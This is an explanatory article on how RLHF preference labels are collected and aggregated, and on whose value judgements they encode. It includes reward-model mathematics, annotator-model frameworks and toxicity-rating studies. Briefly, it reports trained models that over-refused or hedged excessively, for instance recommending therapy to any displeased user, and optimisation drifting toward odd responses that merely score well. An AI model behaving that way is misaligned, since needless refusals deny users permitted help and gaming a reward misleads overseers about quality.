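# Subjectivity and Value Judgements in the Preference Labels Used to Train Language Models

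## How pairwise comparisons are used to train a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions usefully, politely or safely. Further stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant, and one of these stages relies on preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt somebody judged better. Companies pay or invite people, called annotators, to make these judgements.

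The standard way to use such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The three-step procedure in the InstructGPT paper became the template for later work.

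### From two responses to a label

In an example prompt from Ouyang and colleagues, a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Before anyone can compare answers, the developers need a model that gives passable ones. At OpenAI, annotators wrote example answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The team then sampled several responses to each new prompt. A language model picks each word according to probabilities, so repeated runs give different texts. Suppose response A is a brisk list of five practical steps, and response B offers some sympathy before giving five ideas, one of which is to leave the job.

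An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their skill at spotting harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the annotators had to infer what someone else wanted. OpenAI asked them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. To save time, they ranked four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 preference labels.

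The label records little of the annotator's judgement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. The developers reduced these answers to a binary signal before training. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties, which they counted as half a vote for each option, and dropped any pair that an annotator found impossible to compare. In both schemes, the label leaves out the annotator's reasons.

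Annotators also disagree with one another. In the InstructGPT project they agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing at random between two responses would give 50% agreement. Developers can resolve disagreements before training by keeping the majority's answer or filtering out contested pairs. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether such labels express real preferences at all, describes both methods as current practice. Developers can also leave conflicting labels in the data and let the reward model average over them. Both approaches are forms of aggregation, the combining of several annotators' judgements into one label or score.

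### From labels to a score

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an altered final layer, so that it outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

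To fit the scores, developers compute a loss for each label and adjust the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if the annotator chooses B. Training on a label for B therefore narrows the gap by more than training on a label for A widens it.

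Suppose ten annotators judge the pair, and seven prefer A while three prefer B. If all ten labels stay in the data, the average loss for this pair is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.7, which means a gap of about 0.85. If the developers instead keep only the majority label, which favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only other pairs and the usual restraints on training then limit the gap.

### Training the language model against the score

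The annotators have now finished their part. OpenAI took 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels attached, had the language model answer them, and had the reward model score the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then made high-scoring answers more probable. It maximised, on average,

r(response) − β log(π(response) / π₀(response)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without it, training can drive the model towards odd responses that happen to score well.

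The method worked by OpenAI's chosen measure, which was annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

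*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(response) / π₀(response)) as the response's score. Developers put these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on it, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

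### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many goals nobody knows how to write one down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula over its sensor readings will often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted. People can still recognise the result they want, so the reward can be learned from their comparisons instead. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

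"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robot tasks, training the reward model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Another advantage of comparisons for language is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert also points out that the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the other, so a pair of wrong answers can still be useful. The method is therefore most attractive where answers can't be judged by correctness. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", and illustrates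 this with two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish.

### What the procedure assumes

If there is no right answer, it is fair to ask what the score measures. Ghafouri and colleagues break the usual reply into three assumptions:

1. The annotator has a preference about the response.
2. The annotation task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal.

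Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators have a preference and whether the label captures it, since people's answers to value-laden questions can shift with wording and occasion. Other researchers have mostly criticised the claim about combining preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumptions hold in some cases. When annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views, disagreement is mainly random error, and aggregation removes it. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response plausibly meet those conditions.

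The Bradley–Terry formula, as RLHF uses it, assumes that different annotators' choices can be combined into one score, because the score r depends on the prompt and the response but not on the annotator. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels come from some underlying reward that developers cannot observe. Under this assumption, a seven-to-three split in favour of response A over response B can only mean that A's shared score is moderately higher and that the choices vary randomly around it. The split might equally have come from seven people who would always choose A and three who would always choose B, but the fitted gap between the scores is 0.85 in both cases. Direct preference optimisation uses the same loss, so it makes the same assumption.

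Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however far apart the options are. This was reasonable for their benchmark tasks. The games and most of the robot exercises had a true reward, hidden from the system during training, so a person who chose the lower-scoring clip had usually made a mistake. The researchers could also check the results against this reward. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Nobody has a comparable true score for career advice. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the main risk of the method comes from this move from control problems to language, where notions of value are vaguer but the optimisation methods stay much the same.

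The formula does not require anyone to treat the three dissenters as mistaken, because the gap between the scores can be read as a summary of how often people choose A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept something similar for a single person. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, they suggest, and training on it can be defensible. This is a good defence of using the formula to predict choices, but a weaker defence of the next stage of the pipeline, where the language model is pushed towards the higher score regardless of how people were split.

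### Where human labels still matter

Much of post-training no longer depends on anyone's preference. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes centred on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, and then to the 2026 pattern of training many specialist models and merging them into one. But a program can only reward what it can check. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, treats mathematics, multiple choice and adherence to a fixed format as checkable, but not open-ended helpfulness, the category that includes the career prompt.

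Developers still use human labels, though often indirectly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry reward model with a generative one, a language model that compares two responses in writing before it scores and ranks them. Its training data still include human comparisons, some of them from Arena, a public site where visitors judge models side by side. The reward model is itself rewarded for matching "ground-truth" rankings, so the method still assumes that there is a correct ranking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the same approach.

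Other teams collect no new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes 75,815 prompts from an older preference dataset, ignores that dataset's labels in training, and gets every reward from an existing open reward model. In an experimental branch of the Indian-language project, two models wrote 98,327 pairs of responses and a third model chose between the responses in each pair. The team had not validated the resulting judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages, so its high benchmark score is evidence that it agrees with other models.

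Public information about how the leading commercial models are trained is incomplete. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

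### Four reasons to choose differently

Labelers may disagree about whether B is better than A because they read the task differently or because their values or tastes differ, and the remedy depends on the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different readings of the task call for a better question, whereas real differences in values may call for models that adapt to the person. They group values and tastes together as genuine preferences, though the two are worth separating because people expect others to justify their values but not their tastes.

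In the career example, an annotator who miscounts A's list and thinks it is one idea short has made an error, and a recount would change the choice. An annotator who simply enjoys B's warmer tone is expressing a taste. Two annotators may differ in interpretation if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and clearer instructions could bring them together. Two annotators who read the task the same way and have every fact right may still differ in values, if one thinks fulfilment matters more than a secure income and the other thinks the opposite. Their choices rest on value judgements, which are judgements about what is good, right or harmful, or about how much one good matters compared with another. An informed person could reject a value judgement without making a factual mistake.

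## Why a judgement of quality can contain a value judgement

An annotator who compares two responses usually answers a question about quality, such as which response is more helpful. The answer can contain a moral opinion even though the question doesn't ask for one. The annotator has to interpret words such as "helpful" and "harmless" before applying them, and then decide how much weight to give each quality in an overall verdict. The preference label records only the verdict, not the interpretation or the weights.

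### Interpreting the words

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant on two sets of comparisons. For one set, annotators chatted with a model about any task they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let annotators "interpret these concepts as they see fit" rather than trying to define the terms.

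Some of the resulting differences concern only the task, and clearer instructions can remove them. Differences over what is "harmful" are harder to remove, because any definition of harm contains a view about what is bad for people. For its final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI defined a harmless response as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or institutions necessary to human wellbeing. An annotator still has to decide whether blunt criticism of a religion is a social harm, and which institutions are necessary to wellbeing. If OpenAI had written rules for those cases too, the label would still have depended on a value judgement, but OpenAI would have made it instead of the annotator.

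In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) call words such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness "empty signifiers". The term comes from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, and refers to words that people view favourably but understand differently. On this view, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness look uncontroversial only because nobody has defined them precisely.

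Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first asked annotators to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Abusive text is harmful in a customer-service chatbot, for example, but useful for training an abuse filter. The team switched to narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

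### Weighing one quality against another

Suppose an annotator has settled what both words mean and scores two responses out of five. Response A gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and response B gets 3 and 4. Give helpfulness a weight w between 0 and 1, and give harmlessness the remainder, 1 − w. The totals are:

A: 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w

B: 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w

The annotator prefers A when 2 + 2w is greater than 4 − w, that is, when w is greater than 2/3. Someone who knows the four scores and sees the label "A is better" can infer only that the annotator's w is above 2/3, so it could be 0.7 or 0.99.

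Even that inference is impossible if the dataset contains only the label, as in ordinary RLHF. Suppose another annotator sees less harm in A and gives it a 3 for harmlessness. A's total is then 3 + w, so the annotator prefers A whenever w exceeds 1/2. An annotator with w = 0.6 would choose B on the original scores and A on the revised ones. So when two annotators disagree about this pair, their labels cannot show whether they weigh harm differently or see different amounts of it.

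People comparing two responses need some rule for trading one quality against the other, and two people who agree on every score may use different rules. They probably don't add up weighted scores in their heads. Some may treat harmlessness as a minimum standard and ignore it once both responses meet it.

Developers can supply the rule themselves. OpenAI's training instructions put helpfulness first and so favour A, while its evaluation instructions favour B. Ouyang and colleagues describe the evaluation priorities as the ones they really cared about. They did not use them in training because they raised difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request, which were left for later.

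The evaluation instructions also allowed an exception. Annotators were to choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. Annotators still had to weigh these qualities against each other when deciding what counted as "much" or "slightly", and the researchers ended by telling them to use their best judgement.

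Anthropic's annotators mostly avoided this trade-off, because each task concerned either helpfulness or harmfulness. The developers faced it instead when they decided how much of each kind of data to use. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels often favoured opposite kinds of response. At an early stage, training had put too much weight on harmlessness, and many of the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Bai and colleagues report that adjusting the balance could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them.

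They also tried multiplying the loss on harmlessness comparisons by various factors, and found that a factor of 2 or 3 gave higher average accuracy than no adjustment. That result doesn't settle the question of weights on technical grounds, because the average counts accuracy on the two kinds of comparison equally, which is itself a choice of weights. Larger models were less sensitive to the factor. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest, so a large model can evidently learn both sets of labels under different weightings. However, neither task had annotators weigh helpfulness against harmlessness where the two conflicted, apart from a written instruction that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

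### Where the argument holds

Plain errors decide many comparisons, and in those cases the argument has little force. If A scores 4 and 4 while B scores 3 and 2, A wins whatever the value of w, so people with very different priorities will give the same label. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with degrees in science or technical subjects saw a reference answer alongside two anonymous responses. They judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Putting correctness above politeness is strictly speaking a value judgement, but hardly anyone would reject it for a question with a known answer.

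Openly contentious prompts also seem to have been a minority in OpenAI's data. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 6.9% were tagged as containing sensitive content, 7.7% as requesting an opinion and 1.1% as requesting a moral judgement. These figures probably understate how often values matter, because a prompt like the one about career enthusiasm may have none of these tags.

Experts can also prefer an answer that they score lower for accuracy or safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose the better of two answers and also scored both. Where a clinician had preferred the answer with the lower score for accuracy or harmlessness, the researchers reversed the label and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. They attributed such choices to surface appeal. Good presentation may indeed have swayed the clinicians, but they may also have thought that a clearer or more complete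 answer was worth a small loss of accuracy or harmlessness. Reversing the label disallows that trade-off by giving accuracy and harmlessness priority over everything else. That may well be the right priority in medicine, but it is a judgement about what matters most, and the researchers made it after the clinicians had made theirs. The rule also fails when one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful, because, as stated, it would reverse the label whichever answer the clinician chose.

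Another reply is that quality is relative to the user's aim. Someone can judge how well a corkscrew opens bottles without approving of drinking, and an annotator can likewise judge how well a response serves the user's aim without sharing it. This works well when the aim is clear, as when a user asks for two paragraphs and one response has five, but less well when the annotator has to guess. About 8% of OpenAI's reward-model prompts were tagged as ambiguous, and annotators could not see where a response would appear. Kirk and colleagues warn that people who try to apply someone else's values may do so in a biased way. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask which response they would rather receive themselves, which replaces the user's aim with the annotator's.

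Other people's interests also matter, not just the user's aim. An assistant that helps plan a bank robbery serves its user but harms others. Somebody has to decide when other people's interests outweigh the user's, and the user's aim cannot settle that. Aims can conflict even among OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

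Some disagreements are only about taste, such as whether exclamation marks are appealing. Developers must still choose whose taste to follow, but the stakes are usually lower. Telling taste and values apart is difficult. Kirk and colleagues found that researchers used "preference" to mean practical usefulness, stylistic taste or principles of behaviour, and often failed to distinguish what everyone would want from what a particular reader likes.

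An annotator's objection to hedging can be a matter of taste, but it can also contain a value judgement. OpenAI told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the trained model hedge too much. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately and then listed several possibilities. One annotator may mark down this response because they dislike its tone, and another because they think an assistant owes its users an answer without needless caution.

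The argument therefore holds only for a narrower class of comparisons, in which neither response is better in every respect, the user's aim doesn't determine which is better, and the remaining difference is more than taste. Personal advice, refusals and contested political questions are likely to produce many such comparisons. Tags on prompts cannot show how large the class is, because whether a comparison belongs to it depends on the pair of responses as well as the prompt.

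### Whose judgement the label is meant to express

If some labels contain value judgements, developers need to know whose judgements they want. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for annotators and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

In the **extension** model, annotators try to answer as the designers would, because the designers have views about how the system should respond but don't have time to judge every pair. A designer who disagrees with a label is therefore free to overrule it.

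On the **evidence** model, annotators know something that the designers don't, and their labels give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a drug dosage is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. Annotators can provide evidence about a community because they are good judges of what other people think, or because together they form a representative sample, as in an opinion poll.

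On the **authority** model, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are, whether or not there is a correct answer to find. Coyne compares a group of annotators to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents to follow their decisions. One might object that people a company hires and instructs can hardly have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, delegate power to them and then keep their distance.

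The weight w in the earlier example means something different on each model. On the extension model, annotators should use the designers' w, and using any other is a mistake. If the labels are evidence about a community, there may be no single w to find, and a seven-to-three split between annotators is information about how w varies across the population. On the authority model, the annotators decide what the trade-off should be. Treating the labels as evidence about a fact makes sense only if there is a correct w, which many people would dispute.

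Coyne draws out what each model implies for the way developers run a labelling project:

| Model | Selecting annotators | Instructions | Checking the labels | Combining the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgements; remove those who diverge too far | Ask which response best fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement between annotators | A single yes-or-no result is usually enough |
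| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Ask for a judgement based on what the annotator knows | Measure agreement between annotators | A single yes-or-no result is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people sensitive to the community's views | Ask what most people would think | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
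| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be allowed to produce | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The advice on checking labels follows from their purpose. Agreement between annotators indicates quality only if they are all applying the same standard. An even split in a referendum, for example, is not evidence that people voted badly.

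The advice on combining labels about facts rests on reasoning like Condorcet's jury theorem. If three annotators each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. Adding more such annotators raises that figure. A majority vote on a preference has no comparable benefit, because the annotators in the minority haven't made an error.

Coyne thinks that the right model depends on the question. Annotators should provide evidence about the facts when judging factual accuracy, and evidence about the community when judging offensiveness. A company may reasonably have its annotators extend its own preferences about tone, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Coyne favours authority for politically controversial topics because the effects reach the whole public. Coyne therefore proposes a separate annotation process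 for each dimension of quality. Someone must still decide how much each dimension counts, and Coyne accepts that the same three models apply to that decision.

### Mixing the models

Evidence and authority can be combined. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts choose jurors at random. Extension is incompatible with authority, because a company that selects annotators for agreement with its designers removes the independence on which the annotators' authority would rest. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because the two have different standards, except when the designers themselves want the labels to track something else, such as the community's view of harm.

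Coyne describes three failures that result from incoherent mixtures:

- **Self-defeat** occurs when parts of the process work against each other. A team might want labels that reflect community standards but remove annotators who disagree with its researchers.
- **Fragmentation** occurs when the instructions leave the purpose unclear. One annotator then guesses at company policy, another at public opinion, and a third gives a personal view, so the dataset combines answers to different questions.
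- **Misattribution** occurs when a company's public account of the labels doesn't match the way it produced them. If it credits experts or the public but kept control itself, responsibility for harmful outputs may appear to pass to the annotators.

Coyne's example of fragmentation is an OpenAI instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The example is slightly unfair, since the same document defined all three words and gave rules for conflicts between them. But the document did not make clear whether "best judgement" meant a personal view, a guess at company policy or a sense of public standards. Better instructions might not be enough. Lambert and colleagues list as an open question whether professional annotators follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values.

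A judgement of quality can still contain a value judgement when a language model replaces the annotators. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses according to written principles. Coyne sees the choice of principles as extension, because the designers write them, while the model applies them using evidence from its training text about what the words mean. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles, which gives the principles a better claim to authority.

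### How two early projects fit the models

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension and Anthropic's 2022 assistant as an example of evidence. The original papers only partly support each classification.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened applicants for agreement with their own judgements. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven, with a soft cut-off of six. Finally, the researchers asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

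All this fits the extension model well, except the last question, which asked for a self-assessment. Coyne argues that this question and the flagging test both borrow from the evidence model, and so are a minor case of self-defeat. The flagging test does not support this reading, because the researchers marked it against their own labels. The self-assessment is closer to the evidence model, since OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content in many areas. But it may fall under Coyne's own exception for cases where designers want labels to track something beyond their own opinions.

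Ouyang and colleagues also name the annotators and OpenAI's customers as influences on the model, and say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They acknowledge that some of the labelling relied on value judgements, which the annotators' identities, beliefs and backgrounds may have affected.

Coyne points out that Anthropic's researchers left the main terms open, did not filter annotators by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". They chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. But the paper's appendix describes a good deal of guidance. Annotators working on helpfulness could consult a page of worked examples on which the researchers graded sample responses. One response gave an invented price for a flight, and the researchers commented that annotators should never reward such behaviour.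 The researchers also discussed difficult cases daily with about 30 selected annotators on Slack. Coyne says the Slack channel diluted the annotators' judgement, but the written examples did so too.

Respect for annotators' independence was only part of the reason for the lack of filtering. Bai and colleagues explain that the usual checks against researchers' labels were hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. They tried having annotators review one another's work, but those who discussed difficult topics often received lower agreement scores. They expected to develop better checks later. The crowd was also small. When the team chose whom to keep, roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues saw a need for something closer to the authority model. They wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed systems behave, and suggested that an independent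 organisation could create the preference data and involve a wider set of stakeholders in its decisions.

The agreement rates do not show which approach worked better. At Anthropic, researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this rate poor, though they suspect that the sample was unrepresentative. OpenAI's rates, 72.6% and 77.3%, were higher, but they measure agreement among annotators rather than with researchers, and on a different task. The difference is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's screening and detailed instructions improved agreement. The 77.3% rate also came from the group that had not taken the screening test.

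Another OpenAI experiment suggests that its annotators had similar preferences, though they had all come through the same hiring process. The team divided them into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. OpenAI collected only one annotator's label for most pairs in the dataset, so disagreement on those pairs could not appear.

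Ouyang and colleagues also cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. This fits poorly with Coyne's suggestion that a project following the extension model can treat the designers' preferences as fairly uniform and disagreement as noise. If researchers differ on about a quarter of pairs, annotators who try to answer as the designers would may have no single set of views to follow.

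### Stable, universal and objective preferences

The review by Kirk and colleagues suggests that much of the early research had the same uncertainties. It covers 95 papers from a search that ended in February 2023, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that researchers often assumed that human preferences and values were stable, universal and objective.

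Stability means that a person would give the same answer on another occasion. Kirk and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences shifted with the presentation of the options or formed cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle, because A's score cannot be both higher and lower than C's. Universality means that different people want the same thing. Many of the papers aimed for "high-quality" text with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. Objectivity means that one response is better regardless of what anyone prefers.

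These assumptions can fail separately. If each annotator always gave the same answers but differed from all the others, preferences would be stable but not universal. Everyone might also like the same style without it being objectively better. Coyne's models each depend on different assumptions. Evidence about facts requires objectivity, while evidence about a community only requires preferences to be stable enough for the results to remain true for a while. The authority model requires neither universality nor objectivity, since people usually vote because they disagree.

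When people's preferences differ, it matters a great deal who the annotators are. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate their models, and that only nine of the 50 papers documented the annotators well. They also ask researchers to state whether annotators should follow a prescribed standard or give their own view. They acknowledge that the line between objective and subjective is blurred. When selecting papers for the review, they initially classified two similar studies of machine translation differently, because translation involves stylistic judgement as well as accuracy.

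Kirk and colleagues recommend staying close to existing legal systems, including human rights law, because they think it dangerous for small independent groups to make value judgements with broad effects on society. Law has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than the opinions of a few dozen contractors or a company's researchers. But rights such as free expression and privacy are abstract, and they can conflict. Courts often have to decide what these rights mean in a particular case and which should give way, and an annotator using them to compare two responses would have to do the same.

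## How annotators' identities and beliefs affect toxicity labels

If a label can contain a value judgement, changing the annotators should sometimes change the label. This is hard to test with preference datasets, because few record much about their annotators. Research on toxicity offers better evidence. A text is toxic if readers judge it to be rude, hateful or offensive, and a toxicity rating is close to what developers want when they ask annotators which of two responses is less harmful. Several teams have had large, varied groups of annotators rate the same texts and recorded the annotators' race, gender, age or politics. One team also measured their beliefs.

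### Beliefs about race and ratings of hostile posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 online posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearwords. Annotators rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings, which were closely correlated, into a single offensiveness score.

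The annotators also answered questions about seven attitudes. The team measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire with items such as whether racial minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. The table shows how these attitudes and political leaning correlate with the average ratings of the five anti-Black posts. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who scored higher on the attitude tended to find the posts less offensive or less racist.

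| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with offensiveness | Correlation with racism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for freedom of offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief in one correct form of English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

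Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. By this measure, racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in annotators' offensiveness scores and 33% in their racism scores, which is a lot for a short questionnaire.

Race and gender mattered much less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Women's scores were 0.32 standard deviations higher than men's. On the same scale as the correlations, race accounts for about 1% of the variation and gender for 2 to 3%. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

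All these differences are small compared with the differences between posts. Annotators rated the anti-Black posts 2.4 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than the other two kinds, so they mostly agreed about which posts were worst, even though they disagreed about how bad those posts were.

The correlation with racist beliefs is harder to interpret than it looks, because some questionnaire items nearly restate the posts. One item states that the government and news media have shown minorities more respect than they deserve, and one of the posts complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white". People who accept a claim will seldom find it offensive. The correlation is therefore consistent with ratings that express values, but factual beliefs may also play a part. Another item states that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States. That is largely a question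 of fact, so some annotators who rated the posts leniently may have been mistaken about the facts.

The study also cannot isolate one belief as the cause. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm, so the rows of the table partly measure the same thing. The annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and were not a representative sample of Americans. The researchers hand-picked the posts as clear examples of each kind.

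A further study by Sap and colleagues more closely resembled ordinary dataset annotation, with 173 annotators rating 571 posts from two existing collections. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the effect was much weaker, with regression coefficients of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. Annotators' politics, gender and race had no significant association with the ratings of these posts.

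Some weakening was to be expected, because the team measured each attitude with one question instead of a full scale, and single ratings vary more by chance than an average over five posts. But a training dataset also consists of single labels on varied posts, so the weaker figures are probably the better guide to how much annotators' beliefs affect such a dataset.

### Dialect, sarcasm and familiarity

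Annotators can also disagree because some of them understand a text better than others. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reviews two studies from 2019 that drew attention to this issue. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API, a public service that scores text for toxicity, was more likely to give high scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on labels from expert annotators, and it flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white users.

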